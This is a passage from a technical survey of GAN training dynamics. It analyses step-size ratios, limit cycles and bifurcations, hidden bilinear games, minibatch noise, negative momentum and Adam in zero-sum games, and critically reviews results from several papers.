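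Training at τ = 1 produced usable images, though worse ones, so the runs do not show that equal steps are unstable. Because the generator's step never changed, a higher ratio always meant a longer discriminator step, and the experiment can't separate their effects. The improvement might have come from a discriminator step of 0.0004, regardless of the ratio.

Li and colleagues instead varied the generator's step size, training Wasserstein GANs with a gradient penalty on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They used simultaneous updates and kept the discriminator's step size at 0.001 while setting the generator's to 0.001, 0.0001 or 0.00001. Equal step sizes gave the fastest convergence and the best images. This need not contradict the other experiment, because a generator with a hundredth of the step size makes less progress in the same number of updates. The two experiments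 suggest that a discriminator that learns quickly helps image GANs and a generator that learns slowly hurts them. They provide little support for any particular ratio, because neither group isolated its effect by varying it while keeping the product of the step sizes constant.

The results of Heusel and colleagues fit this reading. In their tests on the DCGAN, the standard convolutional GAN from the previous section, the best step size for the generator was 5 to 50 times the discriminator's on all four image collections. The rule would lead one to expect the reverse. They answer that a step size doesn't translate directly into how much one player disturbs the other. The change of units above shows that this is correct, so the ratio of step sizes alone cannot confirm or refute their theory.

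### When the discriminator is too strong

Near an equilibrium with a = 0 and c > 0, a stronger discriminator does little harm. In the example with b = ½ and c = 0.02, if the generator is very slow, the discriminator's step size can grow to almost 100 before it fails to settle on its best reply. The reverse slide that Yadav and colleagues mention cannot take the original GAN loss L to plus infinity, because L cannot exceed 0. Even if the discriminator's weights grow without limit, L only slowly approaches 0. An overpowering discriminator therefore harms training by stalling the generator.

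In the penalised Dirac-GAN, the local theory can be badly wrong far from the equilibrium. With the generated point at θ = 5, μ = 0.3 and the discriminator at its best reply, extrapolating from the equilibrium predicts that the generator returns at a speed of 4.2. Its actual speed under the saturating loss is 0.025, because the discriminator assigns the generated point only a 4% probability of being real. Stopping the discriminator earlier, when that probability is about 22%, would more than double the speed. Under the non-saturating loss, the speed against the fully trained discriminator is 0.62. Heusel and colleagues want a discriminator that always keeps up with the generator, which is ideal near the equilibrium but can provide almost no useful gradient when the generator is far away.

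Fiez and Ratliff similarly warn about step-size schedules whose ratio grows without limit. They write that the faster player settles too quickly and progress stalls, which in a GAN can mean vanishing gradients or mode collapse. Their theorem requires only a constant, finite ratio, which they count as an advantage.

In a training log, L should fall and the generated samples should change rapidly when the generator overpowers the discriminator. When the discriminator overpowers the generator, L should stay just below its maximum and the samples should barely change. The strongest hint of the second failure in these experiments comes from the CelebA runs of Heusel and colleagues. With both step sizes at 0.0005, all eight runs eventually diverged, and the best FID was 21.4. Reducing only the discriminator's step size, to 0.00001, lowered the FID to 12.5. This rules out the explanation that the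 discriminator was learning too slowly to keep up with the generator. But Heusel and colleagues did not report the size of the generator's gradients, so the discriminator may have stalled the generator or may just have been taking steps too large for its own loss.

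## Limit cycles and bifurcations away from equilibrium

The eigenvalues at a saddle point determine whether nearby players leave it, but not where they go. In a linear model, growth of 0.5% per round continues forever. In a real game, the terms that linearisation drops become important as the players move away, and they can stop the growth or speed it up. Even when a saddle point is linearly stable, these terms can prevent players who start further out from ever reaching it.

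### Four kinds of motion that never settle

A small extension of the local quadratic model shows most of the possibilities. Set b = 1, give both players the same curvature a, and add a quartic term of strength k for each:

L = (a/2)x² + (k/4)x⁴ + xy − (a/2)y² − (k/4)y⁴.

Under the gradient flow, the squared radius r² = x² + y² changes at the rate −2ar² − 2k(x⁴ + y⁴). Around a circle, x⁴ + y⁴ averages ¾r⁴. If a and k are small enough for the orbit to stay nearly circular, the radius therefore obeys

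dr/dt ≈ −ar − (3k/4)r³.

With a = k = 0, every circle around the saddle point is an orbit, and the point is called a centre. With a = −0.03 and k = 1, small orbits grow and large ones shrink toward a single loop of radius 0.2. This loop is a limit cycle, which means an isolated closed orbit. With a = −0.03 and k = 0, orbits grow without limit, and their radius doubles every 23 units of time. A trajectory can keep returning close to its earlier points without ever closing only if there are at least two pairs of parameters.

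| Loss | Motion under the flow | After a small push |
|---|---|---|
| xy | closed circle, one of a continuous family | stays on a neighbouring circle |
| a = −0.03, k = 1 | limit cycle of radius 0.2 | returns to the same cycle |
| x₁y₁ + √2·x₂y₂ | never closes, but comes back arbitrarily close to its start | stays on a neighbouring orbit |
| a = −0.03, k = 0 | spirals outward without limit | keeps spiralling outward |

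A centre, a limit cycle and a recurrent orbit can look alike in a training log because each produces an oscillation of roughly steady size. Restarting training at a different distance from the equilibrium helps distinguish them. Players that start near an attracting limit cycle return to the same oscillation, while the amplitude around a centre depends on where they started.

### Three update rules on a one-layer GAN

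*Limiting Behaviors of Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization via Continuous-Time Systems* (Grimmer, Lu and colleagues, 2022) looked for these behaviours in a very simple GAN. The data were the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, each a vector of 3,072 numbers. The generator added a trainable vector to standard normal noise, so it could only shift the noise distribution. The discriminator was a single logistic unit with one weight per pixel value. Each player's parameter vector started with 1 in the first coordinate and 0 in the others, close to an approximate equilibrium at the origin. Both players used a step size of 0.2, and each minibatch held 10 samples.

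Simultaneous updates spiralled outward, while alternating updates settled into a loop around the origin. Extragradient, which updates using the gradient computed after a trial step, converged to a region near the origin. Batch sizes of 1 and 100 gave the same three outcomes, with different amounts of scatter.

Grimmer and colleagues then added the penalty terms (γ/2)‖g‖² for the generator's shift g and −(γ/2)‖d‖² for the discriminator's weights d, which pull both g and d toward zero. With a mild penalty, the simultaneous method stopped diverging and followed an attracting cycle. The cycle shrank as γ increased and collapsed to a point between γ = 0.4 and γ = 0.6. Alternating updates also converged once γ was large enough, at some value below 1.

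### The drift that a finite step adds

All three update rules approach the same gradient flow as the step size goes to zero, so the flow cannot explain why they behave differently. Grimmer and colleagues use a differential equation that includes the first-order correction in the step size. Deriving this equation for simultaneous updates on L = bxy takes only a few lines.

Write z for the pair (x, y) and J for the matrix with rows (0, −b) and (b, 0), so that the flow is dz/dt = Jz. One simultaneous round with step size h moves the players to exactly z + hJz. Following the flow for time h takes them to

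z + hJz + (h²/2)J²z + …

Since J² is −b² times the identity matrix, the third term equals −(h²b²/2)z. It bends the path inward and keeps it on the circle, and the straight step lacks it. A differential equation that reproduces the step must therefore cancel this term by adding an outward push:

dx/dt = −by + (hb²/2)x

dy/dt = bx + (hb²/2)y

With the extra terms, the squared radius grows at the rate hb²r², so the radius grows by a factor of e^(h²b²/2) over one round. For the Dirac-GAN with a step size of h = 0.2, this factor is 1.00501, and the exact value is 1.00499. When h is zero, the extra terms vanish and the trajectories are circles.

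For alternating updates, the correction is +(hb²/2)x for the generator and −(hb²/2)y for the discriminator. The generator's expansion offsets the discriminator's contraction, and the equation conserves x² + y² − hbxy, whose level curves are the tilted ellipses found earlier. Grimmer and colleagues print the cross term with the opposite sign, so their ellipse tilts the wrong way. For extragradient, both corrections are negative and the orbit shrinks.

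The correction can turn a convergent game into one with a limit cycle. In the quartic example with a = 0.05 and k = 1, the flow converges. Simultaneous steps of 0.2 add an outward push of 0.1, twice the friction, and the players settle on a cycle of radius 0.26. Alternating steps of 0.2 converge, and so do simultaneous steps below about 0.1. Reducing the step size can therefore help show whether a cycle in a training run comes from the flow or from the discrete steps, because a cycle that belongs to the flow will survive.

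### A test that is stricter than stability

From the corrected equation, Grimmer and colleagues derive conditions for a saddle point to attract simultaneous updates. With one parameter per player, these are

a + (h/2)(a² − b²) > 0 and c + (h/2)(c² − b²) > 0.

They describe such conditions as sufficient and almost necessary for local convergence. That is true only under their definition of attraction, which requires the ordinary (Euclidean) distance to the saddle point to start shrinking immediately from every nearby position. Asymptotic stability is a weaker condition that allows the distance to rise at first, provided that players who start close to the saddle point stay close and eventually converge to it. In the corrected equation, asymptotic stability requires both the determinant and the sum of the two left-hand sides to be positive.

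A GAN's saddle point may be stable even if it fails the first condition. Where the generator matches the data, a is zero and the condition becomes −hb²/2 > 0, which never holds when the players are coupled. Yet Nagarajan and Kolter's example with uniform data, where c = 0.1 and |b| = 1/3, converges under simultaneous updates for any common step size below 0.9. If only the generator is displaced and h = 0.2, the first round moves only the discriminator, which increases the distance from the saddle point by about 0.2%. The discriminator's friction later reduces the distance by more than that.

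### How a limit cycle appears or disappears

In the quartic example, the eigenvalues at the origin are −a ± i. As a decreases through zero, the pair crosses the imaginary axis and the origin becomes unstable. This is a Hopf bifurcation, and the quartic term determines which of two forms it takes.

If k is positive, the bifurcation is supercritical. As a falls below zero, an attracting cycle of radius √(−4a/3k) grows from the origin, so slightly too little friction causes only a small, steady oscillation. If k is negative, the bifurcation is subcritical. While a is still positive, a repelling cycle of radius √(4a/3|k|) surrounds the stable origin, and players who start outside it escape. The cycle shrinks as a falls, and after it reaches the origin, even players who start very close are driven far away. In general, the sign of the first Lyapunov coefficient distinguishes the two forms. This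 coefficient depends on second and third derivatives of the motion, which do not affect the eigenvalues.

Grimmer and colleagues interpret the shrinking cycle in their CIFAR-10 runs as a supercritical Hopf bifurcation. To check this, they reduced the GAN to one parameter per player, with real data and noise that each take the values 1 and −1 with equal probability. With a step size of 0.2, simultaneous updates failed to converge for γ up to 0.25 and converged for γ of 0.325 and above. They calculated a γ threshold of 0.26872 and a Lyapunov coefficient of −0.112, which has the sign a supercritical bifurcation requires.

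These numbers do not follow from the paper's printed loss. In that loss, the logarithm gives the discriminator friction c = ½, and |b| is also ½. Without a penalty, one simultaneous round then has determinant 0.9 + 0.01 = 0.91, so the players spiral inward. Reversing the sign of the unpenalised loss changes the friction from ½ to −½ and gives exactly the reported threshold.

A related error affects their theorem that, for Gaussian data, simultaneous updates move away from the equilibrium unless a penalty stabilises it. The proof gives the wrong sign to the real data's contribution to the discriminator's friction. With the correct sign, the friction in each direction is a quarter of the sum of the real and generated variances, and small enough steps converge without a penalty, as Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem predicts.

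The CIFAR-10 runs raise the same doubt. Their noise has variance 1 in every direction, so c should be at least ¼ everywhere, which is enough to outweigh the drift from simultaneous steps of 0.2. Steps could still be too long in any direction where the image variance exceeds about 39, but the players would then overshoot back and forth without circling. The three reported trajectories look like those of a game without friction. They illustrate well how the update rules differ, but they are weak evidence that this GAN needs a penalty.

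Their polynomial examples do not depend on the sign of a GAN loss. One of them has the loss

L = g(x) + bxy − g(y), with g(x) = −(x² − 1)(x² − 9),

and a step size of 0.002. Both players have friction 20 at the origin, and the bifurcation is subcritical. The exact linear test, (1 − 0.04)² + 0.002²b² < 1, gives stability for couplings up to 140. The corrected differential equation puts the limit at 143, and Grimmer and colleagues observed a change at about 135.

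The repelling cycle explains why training fails early, while the origin is still stable. Averaging around the orbit, as in the quartic example, gives the cycle a radius of about 1.2 at a coupling of 125 and about 0.7 at 135. Players that start at (1, 1), a distance of 1.41 from the origin, are already outside the cycle at 125. Those that start at (½, ½), a distance of 0.71, escape once the coupling reaches about 135.

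Replacing g with −g in the same game gives both players negative friction, so each would gain by leaving the origin. Extragradient still converges to the origin once the coupling is strong enough, which makes the origin stable but undesirable. Convergence begins at a coupling of about 165, while the predicted value is 143. The preprint of the same title by Grimmer, Lu and colleagues (2020) attributes this gap to the higher powers of the step size that the differential equation omits.

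### Games hidden behind the networks' outputs

In these small models the parameters enter the loss almost directly, whereas in a GAN they determine the networks' outputs, and the networks compete through those outputs. *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras, 2019) studies a class of games with this structure, called hidden bilinear games.

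Suppose that each player chooses between two actions. The generator's parameters θ produce a probability f(θ) of its first action, and the discriminator's parameters ψ produce a probability g(ψ). Apart from a constant, the loss is

L = v(f − p)(g − q),

where v is a fixed number and (p, q) is the equilibrium of the underlying bilinear game. The gradient flow is

dθ/dt = −v(g − q)∇f

dψ/dt = v(f − p)∇g

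The generator always moves along the gradient of its own output. The discriminator affects only how fast it moves and whether it goes forward or backward. However many parameters the generator has, it stays on a single curve, the one that simple gradient ascent on f would trace. The same holds for the discriminator, so the two outputs f and g determine the whole state. Flokas and colleagues show that the flow conserves

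H = ∫ (u − p)/‖∇f‖² du + ∫ (u − q)/‖∇g‖² du,

where the first integral runs from p to f, the second from q to g, and each gradient is taken at the point on the player's curve where its output is u.

H is zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else, so players who start elsewhere never reach it. Flokas and colleagues prove that their orbit is periodic if the start is "safe", meaning that neither player begins where the gradient of its own output is zero and each can reach its equilibrium output along its curve. The time averages of f and g still converge to p and q.

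Matching pennies with one parameter per player makes the result concrete. In this game one player wins if the two coins match, and the other wins if they differ. With f = σ(θ), g = σ(ψ) and p = q = ½, the loss is tanh(θ/2)·tanh(ψ/2), which is neither convex in θ nor concave in ψ. The conserved quantity becomes

H = cosh θ + cosh ψ − 2.

Near the origin the orbits are almost circles, and further out they look like squares with rounded corners. The sigmoid changes their shape but adds no damping.

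With more than two actions, the orbits need not close. Flokas and colleagues let a separate group of parameters control each output and use extra variables to enforce the constraint that probabilities sum to 1. If the outputs are sigmoids, the flow is Poincaré recurrent, like alternating updates in the pure coupling game. Under simultaneous updates with finite steps, H never decreases from a safe start, which again rules out convergence. Other researchers have proved that discrete steps can produce chaos in ordinary bilinear games, meaning that tiny differences between starting points grow exponentially.

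Unsafe starting points can lead to a different failure, a spurious equilibrium. In matching pennies, for example, f could have a local maximum of 0.4 and g a local minimum of 0.4. The generator's updates raise f while g is below ½, and the discriminator's updates lower g while f is below ½, so both get stuck at 0.4. Every nearby starting point leads there. Both gradients vanish and the run appears to have converged, although the generator would do better with an f above ½. Flokas and colleagues prove that such equilibria can attract a set of starting points with positive volume, for both the flow and finite steps.

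Hidden bilinear games are closer to the Wasserstein GAN than to the original GAN. The original's logarithm makes L curved in the discriminator's outputs, so the conservation law need not hold. The recurrence theorem also assumes that each output has its own parameters, whereas a neural network shares weights across its outputs. Spurious equilibria depend less on these assumptions, since they require only that each network can get stuck at a poor local optimum.

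### Cycles around a stable saddle point

A repelling cycle and an attracting one can surround a saddle point that is stable. Pethick, Latafat and colleagues (2023), in *Escaping limit cycles*, construct such games from polynomials. In one of them the radius obeys

dr/dt = −r(r² − 9/16)(r² − 1)

while the players rotate at a steady speed. Players who start within ¾ of the origin converge to it. All others, except those exactly on the repelling cycle at ¾, approach the attracting cycle at radius 1. This game is not zero-sum, but Pethick and colleagues also give a zero-sum example,

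L = xy + w(x) − w(y), with w(u) = 2u⁶/21 − u⁴/3 + u²/3.

The origin is a global Nash equilibrium and locally stable. Averaging the motion around a circle gives a repelling cycle at a radius of about 1.05 and an attracting one at about 1.31. Simultaneous updates with a step size of 0.2 shrink the repelling cycle to a radius of about 0.9, so training succeeds from fewer starting points when the step size is larger.

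Changing the algorithm often doesn't prevent cycling. Pethick and colleagues cite a 2021 proof by Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher that a large family of methods, including extragradient with shrinking steps, can converge to attracting limit cycles. When Pethick and colleagues simulated the zero-sum polynomial with noisy gradients, extragradient with shrinking steps ended up on the cycle, but a version that kept the trial step long and shrank only the final update escaped it.

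One way to try to exclude cycles is to require that each player's own problem be easy, commonly through the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition. Under this condition, the squared norm of a player's gradient is at least a fixed positive multiple of the gap between its current loss and the lowest loss it could achieve against the same opponent. A player that satisfies the condition cannot get stuck at a poor local optimum, and it converges exponentially against a fixed opponent.

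*PL conditions do not guarantee convergence of gradient descent-ascent dynamics* (Mourrat, 2026) shows that the dynamics can fail to converge even when both players satisfy the PL condition. The counterexample has one parameter per player and a single point where both gradients vanish. Near that point, L is the local quadratic model with a = c ≈ 0.253 and b = 1, so the flow brings the players about 80% closer to the point in each turn. Further out, the loss changes gradually until the flow conserves a quantity resembling x⁴ + y⁴ in rotated coordinates, and the players circle forever. The same holds in a variant where the loss is strongly convex for the generator. The cycles form a continuous family, like those around a centre, and the proof covers only the flow.

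*Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games* (Ha, October 2026) extended the result to finite steps. Its game has two generator parameters u and four discriminator parameters, and the discriminator satisfies the PŁ condition. When the discriminator plays its best reply, the generator's loss is ½‖u‖², which is strongly convex. A simpler version with only two discriminator parameters spirals into the equilibrium. The two additional parameters counteract this inward motion and create an attracting cycle on which u moves around the unit circle. Players who start near the cycle stay near it under both simultaneous and alternating updates, for all equal step sizes up to some fixed limit, and ‖u‖ never falls below ½. Alternation removes the outward drift of the pure coupling game, but it does not remove this cycle, which is already present in the continuous-time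 flow.

Ha also proves, by rescaling the two players, that a faster discriminator guarantees convergence in such games only if the step-size ratio is at least of order κ², where κ is the condition number. The local threshold of Li and colleagues was of order κ. The thresholds differ because of cycles that a linear test at the equilibrium cannot detect.

These games were designed to contain cycles. They prove that local stability and well-behaved individual problems do not guarantee convergence, but we cannot infer from them how often trained GANs encounter such cycles.

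The shape of the set of equilibria can be another obstacle to stability. *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria* (Soleymani, Farina and colleagues, 2026) constructs a quadratic zero-sum game with three parameters per player, each between 0 and 1. Its first-order equilibria, where neither player can gain to first order by a small permitted move, are a closed loop of six edges and one isolated point. The paper proves that no continuous, deterministic update rule that leaves every equilibrium fixed can make the whole set a stable attractor for all starting points. Similarly, in two dimensions, a disc cannot shrink continuously onto its rim while the rim stays in place, because the disc would have to tear.

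The theorem covers gradient descent-ascent, extragradient and methods with momentum, whatever their step sizes. It does not rule out random or discontinuous methods, or methods designed to reach one particular equilibrium. The loop also depends on limits on the parameters, and most GANs are trained without such limits on their weights.

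## Minibatch noise, momentum and Adam

The orbits so far came from exact gradients. The word "stochastic" in Yadav and colleagues' remark refers to the random errors of minibatch gradients, which have mean zero. These errors are nearly harmless when a single network descends a bowl-shaped loss, because the slope corrects each random displacement. The pure coupling game L = bxy has no slope that corrects them.

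### Noise on an orbit without friction

Suppose the generator uses the gradient by + ξ and the discriminator bx′ + ζ, where ξ and ζ are independent errors with mean zero and variance σ². Without errors, alternating updates conserve the energy x²/α + y²/β − bxy. The errors displace the players by −αξ in x and by βζ − αβbξ in y. Because the energy is quadratic, its new value is the old one, plus terms linear in the errors, which average to zero, plus the energy of the displacement itself:

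αξ² + βζ² − αβbξζ.

This has mean (α + β)σ², so the expected energy rises by exactly that amount every round, wherever the players are. With equal step sizes h, the expected squared radius grows by about 2h²σ² per round. The players wander across the nested ellipses, and their typical distance from the saddle point grows as the square root of the number of rounds.

Friction stops the wandering. If the discriminator has curvature c, the squared radius shrinks by a fraction of about hc per round, and the gain and the loss balance at

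x² + y² ≈ 2hσ²/c.

The players then fluctuate around the saddle point by roughly this amount. The table below gives their root-mean-square distance from the equilibrium when they start exactly there, with |b| = ½, h = 0.2 and σ = 0.1. The friction of 0.02 is that of a Dirac-GAN whose data have a standard deviation of 0.2. The original Dirac-GAN has no minibatch noise, because all its real samples are identical.

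| Rounds | Alternating, c = 0 | Alternating, c = 0.02 | Simultaneous, c = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 0.89 | 0.44 | 41 |
| 10,000 | 2.8 | 0.45 | about 10²¹ |

After 100 rounds the three runs are hard to tell apart. Noise alone causes a slow drift under alternating updates. Under simultaneous updates, it pushes the players off the equilibrium, and the outward spiral then carries them farther away.

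*Stochastic Hamiltonian Gradient Methods for Smooth Games* (2020) proves a similar result for a method that descends the squared length of the gradients, which is bowl-shaped in this game. With a constant step size γ, the players approach a neighbourhood of the solution exponentially fast. The squared radius of that neighbourhood is at most 2γσ²/μ, where μ is the strength of the pull. This bound has the same form as the result for the cloud above.

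### What smaller steps and averaging can repair

Without friction, shrinking the steps limits the drift but does not bring the players back to the equilibrium. If h = 0.2/k in round k, the noise adds only about 0.0013 to the expected squared radius over an infinite run, but the players' initial distance from the equilibrium remains.

With friction, the cloud shrinks along with h, so decreasing steps do lead to the equilibrium. But they also weaken the friction, whose total effect depends on the sum of the steps. At a constant step size of 0.2, the example above needs about 250 rounds to reduce the squared distance to 37% of its initial value. With a step size of 0.2/k^0.6 in round k, it needs about 100,000.

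Even this remedy fails for extragradient, the method that updates with gradients taken after a trial step. Hsieh, Iutzeler and colleagues (2020), in *Explore Aggressively, Update Conservatively*, analysed it on L = xy with noise in one player's gradient. If R is the expected squared radius, one round changes it to

(1 − h² + h⁴)R + (1 + h²)h²σ².

The inward pull and the noise both scale as h², so smaller steps weaken them equally. At a constant step size, R settles at σ²(1 + h²)/(1 − h²), which stays above σ² however small h is. Hsieh and colleagues prove that with any positive amount of noise, no schedule of step sizes brings R to zero. They fix this by using a long trial step γ and a short update step η. The pull is then of order γη and the noise of order η², so the pull outweighs the noise as η shrinks. In their simulation, ordinary extragradient with steps of 1/t^0.6 kept cycling, while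 the modified version with γ = 1/t^0.1 and η = 1/t^0.9 converged.

Averaging works better. In the pure coupling game, noise adds one term to the earlier formula for the average over T alternating rounds:

average of y = (x₀ − x_T)/(αbT) − (average of ξ)/b.

The drift makes x_T grow only as √T, so both terms shrink as 1/√T. After 10,000 rounds in the example without friction, the players are typically 2.8 away from the saddle point, but the average of y is off by at most about 0.004.

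*On the Convergence of Stochastic Extragradient for Bilinear Games using Restarted Iteration Averaging* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2021) proves the same 1/√T rate for averaged extragradient. Given a known lower bound on the weakest coupling, restarting from the average at scheduled times also makes the influence of the starting point fade exponentially. As in the noiseless case, the guarantee does not extend to averages of a neural network's weights.

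### Noise that grows with the parameters

Minibatches also add noise to the coupling b. If each half-step replaces b with b plus an error of variance s², the error in the generator's gradient is proportional to y. The expected squared radius now grows exponentially, by a factor of about 1 + h²s² per round. When s equals |b|, it grows as fast under noisy alternating updates as the squared radius does under simultaneous updates without noise.

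Chavdarova, Fleuret and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Noise in GAN Training with Variance Reduced Extragradient*, built a game in which noise of this kind defeats extragradient. It has n pairs of parameters, and the i-th data sample contains only the product of the i-th pair. Each round draws one minibatch for the trial step and another, independently, for the update. There are three cases for any given pair:

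- The update minibatch misses it, and nothing changes.
- Both minibatches contain it, and extragradient works as intended, multiplying the squared radius by 1 − h² + h⁴.
- Only the update minibatch contains it. The trial step has then not moved this pair, so the update is an ordinary simultaneous one and multiplies the squared radius by 1 + h².

If each minibatch holds a fraction f of the data, the expected factor is

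1 + fh² − f²(2h² − h⁴).

This exceeds 1 for every step size when f is at most one half. With h = 0.2, the full data set gives 0.962 per round and minibatches of 10% give 1.003. Two small minibatches rarely share a sample, so the method loses its correction almost everywhere. The theorem also holds with a little friction, provided the step size is larger than the friction parameter.

The example depends on drawing separate minibatches for the trial step and the update. If both use the same minibatch, every pair in it contracts and the game converges. Li and colleagues study this shared version and find that it does not guarantee convergence in general. When some noise remains at the equilibrium, the last iterate only reaches a neighbourhood of it, so they average the iterates.

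Chavdarova and colleagues instead reduce the noise. Their method, SVRE, occasionally stores a snapshot of both networks and computes the full gradient there. For each later sample, it takes the gradient at the current parameters, subtracts the same sample's gradient at the snapshot and adds the stored full gradient. This estimate equals the current full gradient on average, and its error shrinks as the current parameters get closer to the snapshot. Of the methods tested on a noisy bilinear game with 100 parameters per player, only SVRE and its variants converged, while alternating stochastic updates failed even after averaging.

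They then trained deep GANs on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. The table lists each method's best FID (lower is better).

| Method | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating, with Adam | 21.70 | 5.66 |
| Extragradient, with Adam | 18.65 | 5.14 |
| SVRE | 23.56 | 4.81 |
| SVRE from an extragradient checkpoint | 16.77 | 4.88 |

With these deep networks, extragradient with Adam eventually collapsed in every run and SVRE in none. But SVRE took longer to converge, and one pass over the data takes about five times as much computation as with plain stochastic gradients. From a random start, it gave the worst CIFAR-10 score of the four. The last row is the most informative, because SVRE kept improving from a point after which the original method diverged. However, the switch changed more than the noise, since SVRE also used constant step sizes instead of Adam, and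 one discriminator step per generator step where the baseline had needed five.

### Momentum in a rotating field

Momentum adds a fraction m of the previous step to the current one. On a single loss, this carries the parameters along a consistent downhill direction. In a game where the players' parameters circle a saddle point, the previous step was tangent to the orbit at the previous position, so it points slightly outward from the current position, which is a little further round. Positive momentum therefore pushes the players away from the saddle point. Negative momentum subtracts part of the previous step, which moves them closer to it.

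Gidel, Askari Hemmat and colleagues (2018), in *Negative Momentum for Improved Game Dynamics*, worked out the eigenvalues for the pure coupling game. If the generator has momentum m₁ and the discriminator m₂, the eigenvalues of an alternating round solve

(μ − 1)²(μ − m₁)(μ − m₂) + pμ³ = 0.

Under simultaneous updates, the last term is pμ² instead. For p = 0.01 and equal momentum, the radius changes per round as follows:

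| Momentum of both players | Simultaneous | Alternating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +4.6% | +3.2% |
| 0 | +0.5% | 0 |
| −0.5 | +0.07% | −0.15% |

Positive momentum also lengthens the effective step, and a momentum of 0.5 doubles it. That can't explain the growth in the alternating column, because longer steps alone leave the alternating orbit closed while p is below 4. With a momentum of 0.5, alternating updates diverge about six times as fast as simultaneous updates without momentum.

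Gidel and colleagues prove that alternating updates converge when one player has momentum −½ and the other has none, for step sizes up to the inverse of the strongest coupling. (Their stated rate is slightly too fast. For small p, the squared distance falls by 2p/9 per round, not p/4.) Simultaneous updates with negative momentum still diverge, because the inward pull is too weak to cancel their outward drift. The growth rates printed for simultaneous updates with momentum cannot hold for small steps, since they remain above 1 even at a step size of zero, where nothing moves. The eigenvalue equation nevertheless supports the qualitative result. Divergence of alternating updates with positive momentum was only a conjecture in the paper, backed by numerical tests. For small p the equation confirms it, giving

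|μ|² ≈ 1 + p(m₁ + m₂ − 2m₁m₂)/((1 − m₁)²(1 − m₂)²).

This formula complicates the interpretation of the paper's GAN experiments. Gidel and colleagues trained residual networks with the saturating loss and alternating updates on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). They kept the generator's momentum at 0.5 and varied the discriminator's momentum and step size. Negative discriminator momentum generally gave better samples and higher Inception Scores, which reward images that are varied and that a trained classifier can recognise. But when m₁ = ½, the factor m₁ + m₂ − 2m₁m₂ is ½ for every m₂. In the pure coupling game, the iterates would therefore diverge at every discriminator momentum, though more slowly when it is negative.

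Something else must have helped the real networks. As one possible explanation, Gidel and colleagues suggest that negative momentum slows the discriminator and so lets more gradient reach the generator, which would address saturation rather than rotation.

### Adam in zero-sum games

Most GANs use Adam, an optimiser that combines momentum with a separate step size for each parameter. Adam keeps a running average of the gradients, with memory m, and another of their squares, with memory ρ. It divides the first by the square root of the second, after adding a small constant ε to prevent division by zero. *Understanding Dynamics of Adam in Zero-Sum Games* (Feng, Ou and Wang, 2026) derives differential equations that approximate Adam with an error of order h³ per step, for simultaneous updates without minibatch noise.

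Close to an equilibrium the gradients vanish, ε dominates the denominator, and Adam acts like gradient steps of size h/√ε with momentum. Feng and colleagues prove that, when rotation dominates, training converges locally exactly when

h/√ε < 2(1 − m²)|r| / ((1 + m²)(r² + ω²) + 2m(ω² − r²))

for every eigenvalue r + iω of the gradient flow. At m = 0 this is the familiar limit for simultaneous updates, and ρ does not appear at all. In Nagarajan and Kolter's example with uniform data, whose eigenvalues are about −0.05 ± 0.33i, the largest stable value of h/√ε is 0.9 without momentum. It falls to 0.31 at m = 0.5 and 0.05 at m = 0.9, and rises to 2.3 at m = −0.5. Adam multiplies each new gradient by 1 − m, so longer effective steps are not the reason. For a single loss the effect is the reverse, and more momentum allows larger steps.

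In the pure coupling game, r is zero, so no step size satisfies the condition and Adam never converges, whatever its settings. The proof doesn't cover the alternating version that most practitioners run, and the table above suggests that alternation matters when m is negative.

Away from the equilibrium, the equations contain a correction proportional to

K = (1 + m)/(1 − m) − (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ).

This correction tends to make each player's step increase the size of the opponent's gradient when K is positive and reduce it when K is negative. It also acts on a player's own gradient, but this effect is small when the coupling is much stronger than the curvatures. A smaller m and a larger ρ both lower K, so they should steer training toward regions where the gradients are small. Lowering m from 0.9 to 0 reduces K by 18, and raising ρ from 0.9 to 0.99 reduces it by 180. For a single loss, earlier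 work found that the opposite changes, a larger m and a smaller ρ, have this effect.

Feng and colleagues tested the prediction by training Wasserstein-type GANs with two network designs on CIFAR-10 and STL-10 (another set of photographs). The minibatch size was 64, and both players used a step size of 0.0002. They varied m while holding ρ at 0.9, and varied ρ while holding m at 0. Smaller m and larger ρ gave smaller average gradients in every setting, and these runs also tended to reach higher Inception Scores.

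The result for m fits the rotation account well. The result for ρ is more ambiguous, because a longer memory of squared gradients also makes the step sizes less sensitive to minibatch noise, an effect the theory leaves out.

### A GAN whose noise acts as friction

Noise can also stabilise training. Wang, Hu and Lu (2018) showed this in *A Solvable High-Dimensional Model of GAN*, using a model they could solve with the noise included. Each real sample is a vector with n entries. It is a randomly weighted sum of a few fixed directions, called features, plus background noise of variance η in every entry. The generator has the same form but must learn the features. The discriminator has a single weight vector and a quadratic loss, not a logarithmic one. Each update uses one fresh real sample, with step sizes τ/n for the discriminator and τ̃/n for the generator.

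The alignments between the true features, the generator's features and the discriminator's vector each sum over n weights, so the random errors cancel. Wang and colleagues prove that these alignments follow deterministic differential equations with an error of order 1/√n, even though the individual weights move randomly however large n is.

The noise still has a systematic effect. Each step adds a random component that would lengthen the discriminator's vector, but the model rescales the vector to length 1, which shrinks its alignment with everything else. This shrinkage appears in the equations as a friction term proportional to τ²η². The pure coupling game has no such term, because its parameters are free to grow.

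If the generator uses the correct feature strengths Λ (the variances of the random coefficients) and both noise levels are η, the theory predicts recovery of all features when τη² is above τ̃/(2τ) times the largest Λ and below the smallest Λ. Wang and colleagues simulated two features with strengths 5 and 3, using n = 5,000, τ = 0.2 and τ̃ = 0.04, so τη² must be between 0.5 and 3 to meet this condition.

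| Noise variance η | τη² | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | oscillation |
| 2 | 0.8 | the generator learns both features |
| 4 | 3.2 | the generator learns only the stronger feature |

In the successful run, the discriminator learned the stronger feature, and the generator learned to reproduce it. The feature then no longer separated real from generated samples, so the discriminator lost it. The same sequence repeated for the weaker feature. When τη² exceeds every feature strength, the generator can fail to learn anything.

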